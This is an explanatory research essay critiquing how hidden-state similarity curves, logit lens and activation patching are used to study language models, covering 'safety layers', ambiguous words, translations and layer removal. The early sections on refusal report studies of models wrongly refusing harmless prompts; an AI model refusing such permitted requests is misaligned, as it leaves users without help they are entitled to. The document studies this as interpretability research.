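*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that base models from the Qwen family already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, which it tentatively attributes to examples of refusals in their training data. This doesn't contradict the curves for Llama and gemma, but we can't assume that a base model is unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper also finds that safety training restructures how models encode harmfulness, which agrees with Li and colleagues that something inside the network changes.

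Zhou and colleagues suggest what that change might be, based on a logit lens analysis of Llama-2-7b-chat. In layers 16 to 24, the provisional next tokens had a positive tone for normal questions and a negative tone for malicious ones. In the base version, both kinds of question led to the same neutral tokens, such as "answer". They propose that the early layers of both versions separate the questions, and that safety training connects this separation to a suitable response.

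### What else could open the gap?

If safety training connects an existing distinction to a response, the gap may reflect the coming refusal more than the recognition of harm. The vector at the last position determines how the answer begins. Li and colleagues observe that refusals start in a few fixed ways, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" in Phi-3 and "I cannot" in Llama-3. They use this to explain why malicious questions remain so similar to one another through all the layers.

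Uniform refusals could also contribute to the gap, but a positive gap requires the malicious questions to point, on average, in a different direction from the normal ones. If both groups had the same average direction, the similarity between a normal and a malicious question would lie between the two within-group averages. Uniform refusals make malicious questions more alike than normal ones, so this similarity would be above the normal–normal average and the gap would be negative. The difference in direction could come from preparing a refusal or from recognising a harmful request.

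The two explanations lead to different predictions about harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such questions in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, using Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained classifiers on 100 malicious prompts that the models had refused and 100 harmless ones that they had answered. The classifiers could not distinguish 100 harmless prompts that the models had refused from malicious prompts. The wrongly refused prompts also had a higher cosine similarity to malicious prompts than normal prompts did.

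One would expect this if the vectors largely encode the coming refusal. In the classifiers' training data, every malicious prompt led to a refusal and every harmless prompt to an answer, so the classifiers could not learn to distinguish harm from refusal. But wrongly refused prompts also tend to contain alarming words, and the model may misclassify them as harmful before it prepares to refuse. Separating these possibilities would require malicious prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, with similar wording in both groups.

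Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so their hidden states can be compared before and after it. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did this for 300 harmless and 300 harmful prompts, using a two-dimensional projection of the final layer's hidden states. The two groups were only weakly separated at the last token before the reasoning and clearly separated at the last token before the answer. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model distinguishes safe from unsafe more strongly later in generation. But the earlier position may also show little separation because the model starts to reason in both cases, whereas at the later position it is about to either answer or refuse. The reasoning text also differs by then, which could separate the vectors by itself. A two-dimensional projection can also miss a clear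 distinction along a third direction, a weakness it shares with an average cosine.

The timing of the gap counts somewhat against the simplest version of the refusal explanation. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the gap opens around layer 9, well before tokens with a negative tone appear in the logit lens output at layer 16. But the logit lens gives mostly meaningless tokens in early layers, so a refusal could begin to form before it becomes readable there.

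Differences in topic and wording could also produce a gap. For their attention maps, Li and colleagues paired "How to rob a bank" with "Who is the president of America", and "How to kidnap someone" with "How many days are in a year". If the 200 questions used for the curves differ in similar ways, the malicious ones are about crime and often ask for instructions, while many of the normal ones ask for facts.

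Li and colleagues respond that a difference in the data should separate the curves from the earliest layers, and in base models too. The argument about early layers is weak because the inputs start with identical vectors at the last position, so a topic difference could also take several layers to appear there.

The comparison with base models is better evidence. The same questions produced no gap in three base models, so differences between the datasets cannot be the whole explanation. Those differences could still contribute to the gap after chat training, which teaches a model to begin its answer differently for different kinds of request. A useful control would compare two harmless categories, such as recipe requests and history questions, in both the base and chat versions of a model. If a similar gap opened in the same layers of the chat model, those layers would not be specific to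 safety.

### Later attempts to find the same gap

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis of normal and malicious pairs with 500 draws per type in their three chat models. The curves overlapped in the early layers, separated quickly from the middle layers on and then stabilised. Li and colleagues had not tested Mistral or Qwen, so the gap is not limited to their original four models. However, the replication's data has the same weakness. The normal prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones were jailbreak prompts, which are often written quite differently. The replication also included no base models, so it neither supports nor weakens the claim about safety training.

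*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) assumes the safety layers exist and looks for them in models that process both images and text. It trains a small addition to the input that makes the model refuse harmful images without changing its response to harmless ones. It then compares each query with and without the addition, layer by layer. The gap between the curves for harmless and harmful queries appeared in exactly the layers that the paper identifies as safety layers for text. Some gap was to be expected, because the addition was trained to change the model's response only to harmful images. The match between the layers is more informative, but it depends on the same kind of curve and could equally mark where the model starts to form a refusal.

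Attempts to locate the layers precisely have been less successful. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four published methods for finding safety-related parts of a model identify the same parts when given different sets of harmful questions. They applied the layer-based method to the same four chat models as the original study but could not identify the safety layers in any of them. The other three methods, which select individual weights or neurons, identified parts that overlapped only partly between datasets.

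This failure concerns the whole procedure, including the scaling and the refusal counts, so it does not show that the gap is absent, but it does make the published boundaries hard to rely on. Li, Yao and colleagues also mention a study from the same period that looked for safety layers by removing layers and measuring how much less safe the model became. For Llama-2's chat model, that study found an entirely different range of layers.

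## When the curve rises again in late layers, has the difference been erased?

The word "bank" starts from the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in one about money. A model has to move the two vectors apart to distinguish the senses. In several studies, however, the similarity curve rises again in later layers, which is called reconvergence.

The cosine similarity may rise again in late layers because the network has removed the difference between the two residual streams. It may also rise because the part they share has grown faster than the difference, even if the difference has grown too. Or the difference may have shrunk but now lie in a direction that the output step amplifies.

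A smaller difference can have a larger effect on the output. Suppose the common part has length 10 throughout. In a middle layer, the difference part has length 5 and lies in a direction that the unembedding matrix scales by 0.1. In a late layer, the difference part has length 3 and lies in a direction that the matrix scales by 2. The cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.83, but the gap between the two outputs grows from 1 to 12 (ignoring the final normalisation).

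### Ambiguous words in three models

Scott and colleagues found reconvergence in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used homonyms, such as "bank", whose meanings are unrelated, and words that have gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. Depending on the model, 156 to 167 sentence pairs for homonyms and 86 to 94 for words with a newer meaning passed their checks.

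At every layer, they computed the cosine distance between the two vectors at the ambiguous word. They also applied the logit lens there and computed the KL divergence between the two provisional predictions. These are the results for homonyms:

| Model | Distance, early | Distance, middle | Distance, late | KL, early | KL, middle | KL, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
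| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages and the others are medians. For Llama and Qwen, the KL columns give ranks between 0 and 1, because some of the divergences were infinite.

In all three models, the distance peaks in the middle layers and then falls, while the KL divergence keeps growing. The pattern is the same for words with a newer meaning. The researchers conclude that the models keep the distinction but encode it less and less in the angle between the vectors.

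They also write that the predictions differ most where the vectors are closest together, but their numbers don't support this. The late distance is larger than the early one in GPT-2 and Qwen, and about the same in Llama. In Qwen's last layer, which produces the prediction, the distance rises back to 0.50. The researchers chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the curves, so the grouped figures describe the pattern but do not test it independently.

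### Swapping the late vectors

Scott and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the late vectors still affect the output. They copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one run into a second, then counted how many of the second run's ten most probable next tokens matched those of the first.

For homonyms in Qwen, the match was about 24 percent when the swap came after early layers, 66 to 69 percent after middle layers and 95 percent after late layers. The late figures were 95 to 96 percent in Llama and 96 to 97 percent in GPT-2. The early figures are probably close to what the two runs share without any swap, since the researchers accepted only pairs with fewer than four of the top ten tokens in common. An early swap has little effect because the vector contains little context yet, and later attention can still add context from the preceding words.

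Swapping the two late vectors had an effect, which would have been impossible if they had become identical, so the difference was not completely erased. The late swaps show little more than that, because copying a vector just before the output almost always copies the prediction too.

The predictions for each pair also had to have a KL divergence above 1, and the ambiguous word had to be at the same position in both sentences. Only 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 other pairs met these conditions. The swap results therefore describe only pairs for which the model's predictions clearly differ. A useful comparison would be pairs whose predictions barely differ. If their vectors reconverge just as much, reconvergence is little help in telling whether the model keeps a distinction.

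### What the model has read when it reaches the ambiguous word

Some of the sentences put the only clue after the ambiguous word, so causal attention prevents the clue from affecting that word's vector. For example, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which are in the logit lens set for all three models, are identical up to and including "pen". The vectors at "pen" are therefore identical at every layer, and both the cosine distance and the KL divergence must be zero. The same is true of "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing", and of the first two sentences listed for "crane".

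A few such pairs among more than 150 hardly change a median. But every pair in this set was supposed to have a KL divergence above 0.5 between its next-token predictions, which is impossible at "pen", so the researchers must have checked the predictions at another position, perhaps the end of the sentence. Passing the check therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictions differ at the ambiguous word, where the curves are measured. The check also removed few candidates, keeping 82 to 88 percent of the original 190 homonym pairs.

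Weak clues are a more common problem. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". When the model reaches "bank" in the first sentence, it has processed only "The". Likewise, only an article precedes "plane" in "The plane took off on schedule" and "mole" in "A mole dug tunnels under the lawn". In such cases the distance reflects other differences between the contexts, such as position, since "bank" is the second word in one sentence and the seventh in the other. The curves for this set show how a word's vector differs between two contexts, which is not always a difference between two senses.

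The sentences for the patching experiment are better, because most pairs have different words before the ambiguous one. For example, the full list contains "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". In the text of the paper, Scott and colleagues instead give the example "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", where swapping the vectors at "bank" would do nothing because the two vectors are identical.

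The paper does not state where the researchers read the predictions after a swap, but they probably read them at the ambiguous word itself, where the model predicts the next token. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry a changed vector to later positions. If they had read the predictions at the end of the sentence, the match would have dropped back towards its early level in the latest layers, except where the ambiguous word comes last, but it stayed near 95 percent.

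### Reordered sentences also reconverge

As a control, in Llama only, Scott and colleagues compared a word across two sentences containing the same words in a different order, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The last column gives the difference between the two medians.

| Layers | Ambiguous words | Reordered sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
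| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

The distances for ambiguous words are larger at every layer, so the researchers conclude that position and grammatical role alone cannot explain them. This is correct, but the comparison favours that result because reordered sentences contain almost the same words, while the two sentences in a homonym pair usually share few. A better control would use the same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences, such as "The bank approved her loan" and "He works at a bank in Leeds".

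The control also makes the late fall less remarkable. From the middle to the late layers, the distance drops by 12 percent for ambiguous words (from an angle of 63 degrees to 59) and by 15 percent for reordered sentences (from 39 degrees to 36). Something that affects both kinds of pair probably causes much of the fall.

Relative to this control, the gap is largest in the early layers and shrinks from there, so the peak in the middle disappears. Differences between medians are only a rough guide, but these provide no evidence that Llama separates the two senses most strongly in its middle layers.

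### Would correcting for anisotropy remove the late fall?

The distances in the study are not corrected for how similar random words are at each layer. Scott and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their conclusion. They cite work that found models of this type most anisotropic in the middle layers, so a correction should make the middle peak higher.

Ethayarajh's measurements suggest the opposite for GPT-2. Random words point in almost the same direction by the last layer, so the distance between them nearly disappears, while the distance between the two uses of an ambiguous word falls by about a fifth over the same layers. In the middle layers, the two uses are about half as far apart as random words (0.215 compared with 0.4). That ratio would fall in the late layers only if random words were still more than 0.31 apart on average. They were probably closer than that, in which case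 the corrected curve would show the two uses moving further apart.

The late fall may be more robust in the other two models. Scott and colleagues describe a study by Ma and colleagues (2025) that did correct for anisotropy and found that the separation between senses rises and then falls in the Llama and Qwen families.

### Does the growing KL divergence show a sharper distinction?

KL divergence also depends on how confident the predictions are, and the logit lens can exaggerate that confidence. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each hidden state by the unembedding matrix and applying softmax, but they don't mention the final normalisation that should come first. If they left it out, the predictions would become more confident with depth simply because the hidden states get longer.

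Suppose there are only two tokens. One run favours the first token by a difference of s between the logits, and the other favours the second by the same amount. The KL divergence is then

KL = s × tanh(s/2)

Making both hidden states s times longer would leave the angle between them unchanged, but it would raise the KL divergence from 0.46 when s is 1 to 4.9 when s is 5 and 20 when s is 20.

The reported values are large enough to make this plausible. The average in GPT-2's late layers is 16.45. If one prediction puts nearly all its probability on its top token, that value means the other gives the same token a probability of about 1 in 14 million. The researchers attribute the infinite values in the larger models to predictions that put nearly all their probability on a single token. Such predictions should be rare right after a word like "bank", which many words could follow.

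The study's third experiment also fits this explanation. The researchers set the activations of one layer to zero and measured what was lost in later layers. In Llama, this reduced the cosine distance by only 4 to 14 percent, but the KL divergence by 95 to 100 percent. They conclude that Llama's predictions are more fragile than its representations. If the normalisation is missing, the reason may simply be that zeroing a layer makes the later vectors shorter, so the predictions become less extreme while the angles stay about the same.

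Answering this question requires checking the code. Until someone does, the growth in KL divergence is only weak evidence that the distinction becomes sharper with depth. The patching results do not depend on the answer, because they use the model's actual output.

### What happens to the difference in these models?

The study reports cosines but not vector lengths. If the two vectors in a pair are equally long, the difference between them grows from the middle to the late layers when the vectors lengthen by more than 22 percent in Qwen, 13 percent in GPT-2 or 6 percent in Llama. If they lengthen by less, the difference shrinks.

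Residual streams often lengthen by more than that, as they did in Dhor and Chen's measurements of GPT-2 small and in the experiment on a much smaller Qwen model, Qwen-2.5-3B. The best-supported explanation for GPT-2 is therefore that the difference grew, but the common part grew faster. The same is likely in Qwen and possible in Llama, but confirming it would require measuring the residual streams' lengths for these sentences.

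Evidence from GPT-2 also suggests that the raw cosine misses a difference that matters for the output. Scott and colleagues computed the cosine distance between the logits as well as between the hidden states. For words with a newer meaning, the hidden-state distance fell from 0.188 in the middle layers to 0.153 in the late ones, but the logit distance rose from 0.290 to 0.410. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates dominate the cosine in GPT-2's last layer but hardly affect its predictions. This probably explains the result, because when these coordinates grow, the hidden states look more alike even if the outputs do not.

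This explanation has less support in the larger models, where the logit distance for homonyms also fell in the late layers, from 0.65 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.71 to 0.61 in Qwen.

### Angles can still track predictions when the average distance falls

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) seem to contradict the idea that late-layer angles are a poor guide to predictions. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of each tested length through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each layer, they measured the angle between the vectors of every pair of passages, then computed the rank correlation between these angles and the KL divergences between the final predictions.

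The tokens near the end of each passage usually differed between passages. For these tokens, the angle between two vectors was unrelated to the similarity of their predictions in early layers, but in roughly the last third of the network, pairs with smaller angles tended to have more similar predictions. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, had no stable relation to prediction similarity. When every vector came from a full stop at the end of a passage, angle and distance both became more strongly related to prediction similarity with depth.

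To test whether angles affect the output, Haim and McNamee used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is". They replaced the direction of the last token's vector with the average direction for a different answer and kept its length the same. In the last third of the layers, this shifted the model's preference towards that answer. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer. They conclude that direction determines the prediction, while length carries contextual information that does not determine it.

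The conclusion about direction is well supported, and for the last vector it follows from the architecture, because the final normalisation discards length. The conclusion about length is weaker, because Haim and McNamee infer it from the failure of straight-line distance without testing what the lengths encode. In the calendar experiment, they gave each vector the average length for a different answer, but this would have changed very little if lengths hardly vary between prompts, as Guda found in other models.

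Their result is compatible with reconvergence because the two studies ask different questions. Scott and colleagues follow the average distance from layer to layer. Haim and McNamee stay within one layer and ask whether pairs that are further apart also have more different predictions. The following invented numbers show how both patterns can occur together:

| Pair | KL divergence of final predictions | Distance, middle layer | Distance, late layer |
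|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "spring" | 2 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| "match" | 3 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| "pitcher" | 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.405 |
| Rank correlation with KL | | 0 | 1 |

The average distance falls by a third, but ranking the pairs by distance now also ranks them exactly by how much their predictions differ. A growing component shared by the residual streams could shrink all the distances like this without changing their order.

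The final normalisation also limits how we can interpret the late fall. Because it discards length, two inputs can produce different predictions only if their last-layer vectors point in different directions. If the difference has changed so that it barely affects the cosine, it must be a small angle in a direction that strongly affects the output.

One could test this directly with Scott and colleagues' data by computing the rank correlation, across the 156 homonym pairs in Qwen, between late-layer distance and the KL divergence of the final predictions at the same word. A high correlation would mean that cosine still reflects the difference on a compressed scale, while a low one would suggest that most of the angle between the vectors has little to do with the prediction.

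### Clean and noisy images

A similar curve appears when the difference comes from noise in an image. *Beyond Logits* compared clean and noisy images with the same text, and found that the average similarity fell to 0.59 near layer 18 of 32 and then partly recovered.

The paper explains this by arguing that residual connections keep the two runs from drifting apart without limit. It assumes that changing a layer's input by some amount changes the layer's update by at most K times that amount, with K below 1. The length of the difference can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + K per layer:

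final difference ≤ initial difference × (1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × … × (1 + K₃₂)

But an upper limit on growth doesn't explain why the similarity rises again. If K were 0.1 in every layer, the difference could still become 21 times longer. The formula also gives the wrong answer for text tokens. They start with no difference, so it predicts that their similarity stays at 1, but the measured average was 0.71. The derivation treats each position separately and so ignores attention, which carries the effect of the noise from the image to the text.

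The difference probably does survive to the output. The paper also tests an existing method for reducing false descriptions, which combines the two runs as follows:

new logits = (1 + α) × clean logits − α × noisy logits

If both runs had the same logits, the method would leave them unchanged for any α. In practice, it changed the predicted distribution substantially, with an average total variation distance of 0.65 (0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap). Part of this change could come from the method's filter, which excludes unlikely tokens, and part may come from comparing predictions after the generated texts had already diverged.

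The later layers therefore probably don't remove the noise completely, but the similarity curve doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the vectors or of their difference, and it has no baseline for unrelated images. If two unrelated images also had a similarity of about 0.59 near layer 18, the noise would have erased nearly everything specific to the image at that depth. If their similarity also rose in later layers, the recovery would have little to do with noise.

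### Translations are most similar in the middle

Translated prompts produce the opposite shape. They start with mostly different tokens but the same meaning, so their similarity should rise first. In Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, *LinguaMap* compares English multiple-choice questions with their translations into Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. The similarity rises sharply in the early layers, stays about level through the middle and declines in the final layers.

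The paper interprets this as three stages, in which the early layers bring the languages into a shared space, the middle layers work on the task, and the final layers prepare output in a particular language. A logit lens analysis of Qwen fits this account, because the words decoded from its intermediate layers favour English until the final layers shift towards the prompt's language. The words decoded from BLOOM do not favour English, although its similarity curve has the same general shape. High similarity in the middle layers is therefore not evidence that a model translates everything into English internally.

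It is not evidence that the model has erased the difference between languages, either. *LinguaMap* also tests training only the final layers, which contain 3 to 5 percent of the parameters. This raised the share of answers in the right language from below 20 percent to over 98 percent across six languages, nearly the same as training the whole model. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the final layers received the same hidden states as before training. If one trained model handled all six languages, those hidden states must still have contained information about which language to use. This agrees with Holmström and colleagues' probes, which could identify a text's language from the hidden states of Qwen3-8B.

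A growing common part therefore explains the early rise better than removal of the language difference does, although that difference may also have shrunk. The common part could be the shared meaning of the two prompts or something that any two prompts share. Because *LinguaMap* averages over all tokens, massive activations at the first token could raise every similarity. If they appear in the early layers and shrink near the end, they would produce a rise, a plateau and a decline even for unrelated prompts.

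Leaving out the first token and adding mismatched translations as a baseline would distinguish these possibilities. The plateau reflects what the questions have in common if correct translations stay clearly more similar than mismatched ones through the middle layers. If mismatched pairs have the same plateau, it is not evidence of shared meaning.

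## Can the curve show that the model uses the difference?

With a good baseline, a similarity curve can show that two hidden states differ because of the property under study, but not that the model uses this difference to produce its output. That depends on what the later layers do with the difference. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the output, as Li and colleagues did when they scaled and froze layers.

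### What the cosine leaves out

Let f be the output under study, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Tokyo". Suppose a researcher changes one hidden state from b to a and leaves the other positions alone. For a small change,

f(a) − f(b) ≈ ∇f · (a − b) = 2 ∇f · d

Here d is the difference part, and ∇f is the gradient, the vector of rates at which the output changes with each coordinate. Cosine similarity depends on d and the common part c, but not on the gradient.

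In this example, the output is 20 times the second coordinate, so the gradient is (0, 20, 0):

| First vector | Second vector | Cosine | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.5, 0) | (10, −0.5, 0) | 0.995 | 20 |
| (10, 0, 10) | (10, 0, −10) | 0 | 0 |

The first pair would look almost identical on a similarity curve, yet its outputs are far apart. The second pair is at right angles but differs only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the output.

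In a real model the mismatch can be much larger. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient. A difference along the gradient therefore has about the same effect as a difference in a random direction that is 64 times as long. If two equally long vectors separated by the longer difference have a cosine of 0.60, two vectors of that same length separated by the shorter difference have a cosine of 0.9999.

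When two prompts differ, their vectors usually differ at several positions, and each position adds its own term:

difference in output ≈ sum over positions of ∇fᵢ · (aᵢ − bᵢ)

A curve for one position covers only one of these terms. Finding all of them takes little computation, because a single backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and position. Researchers call this estimate attribution patching.

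### Large changes that barely affect the output

The gradient describes only a vector's immediate surroundings, so the estimate can fail when two hidden states are far apart. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured what happens between them. They took the last token's vector after the first layer from two prompts, A and B. Then they ran prompt A again with that vector replaced by a mixture,

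A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each mixture, they measured how far the last layer's vector moved from its normal value.

For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed near either end of the path but changed sharply in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a roughly even rate.

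They then repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while the change was almost even in models with random weights. They report similar results for several other model families, but not for Gemma.

A fall in similarity can look more important than it is when it happens inside a stable region. Suppose A and B have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.5, and the output jumps halfway along the path from A to B. Over the first 45 percent of the path, the cosine with A falls from 1 to 0.89 and the output barely changes. Over the next 10 percent, the cosine falls only from 0.89 to 0.84, but most of the change in output happens there.

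The gradient is misleading here too. It is close to zero at both ends of the path, so it predicts almost no effect even though replacing A with B changes the output completely. Averaging the gradient over enough points along the path gives the true difference. However, the mixtures are artificial and the other positions still held the context of prompt A, so the experiment does not show how often two natural prompts fall in the same region.

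### Layers that hardly turn the vector but matter a lot

The best-documented failure of cosine similarity as a measure of importance comes from research on which layers can be removed from a model. A common method scores each layer by one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and its output, and treats low-scoring layers as dispensable. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that for any labelled dataset and any positive score, however small, there is a transformer that classifies every input correctly but gets every input wrong when its lowest-scoring layer, which has exactly that score, is removed.

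The proof builds such a model from three blocks. In its simplest form, each vector has three coordinates, and the model chooses class 0 if the first coordinate is larger than the second and class 1 if it is smaller. With convenient numbers, the construction looks like this:

| Stage | Full model | Without block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Block 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
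| Block 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | |
| Block 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and removes the 100 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | Class 0 | Class 1 |

Block 2 leaves the vector's direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.99995 between its input and output. The other two blocks turn the vector by almost 90 degrees, mainly by adding and removing a large number that doesn't affect the answer. Block 2 still determines the answer, because block 3 amplifies the small value that block 2 adds.

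Hinostroza and colleagues then removed one layer at a time from the middle 28 layers of each of three models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and compared the layer's cosine score with the resulting loss of accuracy on ten datasets. Layers that changed their input more tended to matter more, but the correlations were only −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. They are negative because a higher score went with a larger fall in accuracy. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation in accuracy loss.

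In the clearest case, removing layer 16 of OLMo reduced accuracy by 66 percent on average, even though the layer's cosine score is low. The score also doesn't reflect how much a layer's importance varies between tasks. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced its accuracy by about 41 percent on a maths dataset and about 1 percent on a programming dataset, while the cosine scores looked nearly the same for every dataset.

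The paper also reports that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases, close to the 96.4 percent expected from a random ranking of 28 layers. The figure sounds worse than it is, because even a good measure would often miss the exact rank by one or two places. The share of ranks that were substantially wrong, 53.6 percent, is more informative, although it depends on the paper's threshold for "substantially".

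Cosine similarity was somewhat useful for choosing which layers to remove. When Hinostroza and colleagues used it to remove a quarter of Llama-3-8B, the model's average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 59.5 percent, compared with 67.5 percent using their own method and 70.0 percent for the full model. Cosine similarity did at least as well as three methods that compare the model's outputs before and after a removal. It took about nine minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for measuring accuracy directly.

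These experiments compare a layer's input with its output, whereas a similarity curve compares two prompts, but the reasoning in the proof still applies. Removing block 2 changes the input to block 3 from (1, 1, 100) to (0, 1, 100). Two prompts could produce the same two vectors, and the curve would then show a similarity of 0.99995 just before the model gave opposite answers. The result about tasks also applies, since a difference between two prompts can matter for one output and not for another.

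The correlations from removing layers do not carry over to differences between ordinary prompts, because removing a layer changes every position at once and can give the next layer inputs that it never received in training. Differences between prompts lie in other directions, and cosine similarity could predict their effects better or worse.

### Copying vectors from one run into the other

Activation patching tests directly whether a difference affects the output. For "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", the procedure is:

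1. Choose the output, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Tokyo".
2. Run both prompts and store the vector at every layer and position.
3. Run the Japan prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and one position with the stored vector from the France run.
4. Let the model compute the remaining layers, and record the output.
5. Repeat this for every layer and every position where the prompts' vectors differ.
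6. Do the same in the other direction, copying vectors from the Japan run into the France run.

The usual way to report the effect is

recovery = (patched output − Japan output) / (France output − Japan output)

A recovery of 0 means the copied vector made no difference, and a recovery of 1 means the model behaves as if it had received the France prompt.

In many studies, one run shows the behaviour of interest and the other doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses "denoising" for copying a vector from the first run into the second, and "noising" for the reverse. Denoising tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

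The two tests can give different results. Suppose two positions each contain the country's name and the model needs only one. Noising either position has no effect because the other is still intact, so a researcher who used only noising would miss both. Denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both positions, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

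### Results that follow from the architecture

Some patching results are certain before the experiment starts. For the two capitals, where the prompts differ only at position four and the model predicts the answer from position five, these are:

| Replaced vector | Recovery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position four, before the first layer | 1 | This is the only difference between the prompts |
| Position five, before the first layer | 0 | The two vectors are identical |
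| Position four, after the last layer | 0 | No attention remains to carry the change to position five |
| Position five, after the last layer | 1 | The output depends only on this vector |
| Positions four and five together, after any layer | 1 | No other position differs |

These cases are useful for checking the code, but they don't show how the model works. The same is true of late swaps at the read-out position in general, including those Scott and colleagues made at ambiguous words. Such swaps succeed whether or not the property under study affects the prediction.

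The experiment can show at which layers recovery shifts from position four to position five. The similarity curve at position five usually drops below 1 in the first layer, but recovery at that position might stay near 0 until layer 15. The early drop would then reflect information that is not yet enough to change the answer. If recovery rises between layers 15 and 20, attention brings in the decisive information in those layers.

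### Choosing controls and an output

A patch can also change the output by disrupting the computation. Suppose the logit difference is +8 in the France run and −8 in the Japan run. Patching in a random vector that destroys all information about the country might bring the difference to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5 even though the model has not moved towards "Paris" in particular. Reporting the two logits separately helps to detect this.

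Another safeguard is to repeat each patch with vectors from other sources. A vector from "The capital of Brazil is" should favour "Brasília", not "Paris". A random vector of the same length shows how much disruption alone changes the output. *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, 2026) found that random vectors sometimes restored correct answers about as often as vectors from a matching clean run, though in one case they did clearly worse. Zeros are a harsher replacement, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for studying reward models, warns that zeros put the network in a state outside its normal range.

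*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared several ways of creating the second input, using models with up to 6 billion parameters, and found that the choice of method and output measure could change the conclusions. It recommends replacing tokens with similar ones, as in a matched pair, because some of the alternatives seemed to make the models behave abnormally.

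A patch can change the logits substantially while barely changing the probabilities. If only two answers are possible and a patch halves the gap between their logits from 10 to 5, the probability of the favoured answer falls only from 99.995 to 99.3 percent. Someone who measures only the probability could conclude that the vector has almost no influence.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Studies with real models show that both failed and successful patches are easy to misread. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions that have one-word answers, both with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. When the model was very likely to give that word without the instruction, it still used it in 44 percent of samples with the instruction, compared with 5 percent when the word was unlikely.

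For 250 of these questions, Rana ran the model without the instruction, took the vector at the position where the answer begins, and copied it into the run with the instruction. The table shows the average change in the probability of the forbidden word. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

| | Layers 0–17 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model had obeyed | less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
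| Model had disobeyed | less than 0.01 either way | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The model may still use the instruction in layers up to 17, even though patching there has no effect. Patching removes what the instruction has contributed to one position, but the instruction's tokens are still in the prompt, and later attention can bring the information back. Rana draws the same conclusion.

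The large effect at layer 27 is just as uninformative about the mechanism. This is the last layer, so replacing its vector reproduces the prediction from the run without the instruction. The +0.38 is therefore the average amount by which the instruction lowered the word's probability in these cases.

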